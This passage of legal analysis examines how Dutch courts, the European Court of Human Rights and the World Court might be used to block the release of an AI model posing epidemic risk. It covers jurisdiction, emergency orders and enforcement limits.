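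Dutch courts can hear a claim against a foreign company over harm that may occur in the Netherlands, but an association needs a sufficient connection with the country to bring one. The courts can decide urgent cases within weeks. If the claimant won, the judge could forbid the developer from offering the model to Dutch users and make it pay a fixed sum for each day it disobeyed.

The developer could comply with an order covering only the Netherlands by blocking access there and releasing the model everywhere else. An epidemic that began abroad would still reach Dutch residents, so the order would give them very little protection. The claimant could ask for a worldwide order, but an American court would have no duty to enforce it. A worldwide order would still put real pressure on a developer with valuable assets or many customers in the Netherlands.

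### The European Court of Human Rights

No one can sue the United States in the European Court of Human Rights, so this example assumes that the developer is British. The claimant would argue that Britain failed to protect the right to life because it let a company release a dangerous model without a licence or an independent check.

The state's knowledge might be the easiest part to prove. A British government institute tests frontier models, often before release. If its staff had seen the same results as the developer, ministers could not say they were unaware of the danger.

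The claimant would find it very hard to get that far. Applicants must normally go through their own country's courts first, which takes years. The judges can issue an emergency measure, but they do so mainly for people facing deportation to a country where they may be tortured or killed. The claimant must also qualify as a victim, and the model endangers her no more than anyone else in Britain. If she won, Britain would have to pay any compensation and correct the fault in its law, but the model would have been released long before.

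### The World Court

Another state could complain that the home government had breached its duty of prevention. It would not have to prove that an attack was probable. Its best argument is the procedural one that the government knew of a plausible danger to other countries and neither assessed the release nor warned them. In the climate opinion, the judges treated a failure to assess as a breach in its own right.

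After sending a diplomatic note to establish a dispute, the complaining state could ask for an emergency order. The judges can rule on such a request within weeks, as they did in Nicaragua's case against Germany. The complaining state would have to show a plausible right and an urgent risk of irreparable harm. Emergency orders bind the state that receives them, and an order to prevent the release until the government had examined the model would give the claimant nearly everything it wanted. The government would still need authority under its own law to stop the company from releasing the model.

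Jurisdiction would probably decide a treaty claim before the International Court of Justice considered anything else. Britain accepts the court's jurisdiction in advance, with exceptions, so a claim over a British developer might go ahead. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it. The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't give the court jurisdiction either, because complaints under it go to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. For a claim over a developer in California, the complaining state would need American consent or another treaty that gave the court jurisdiction over the dispute.
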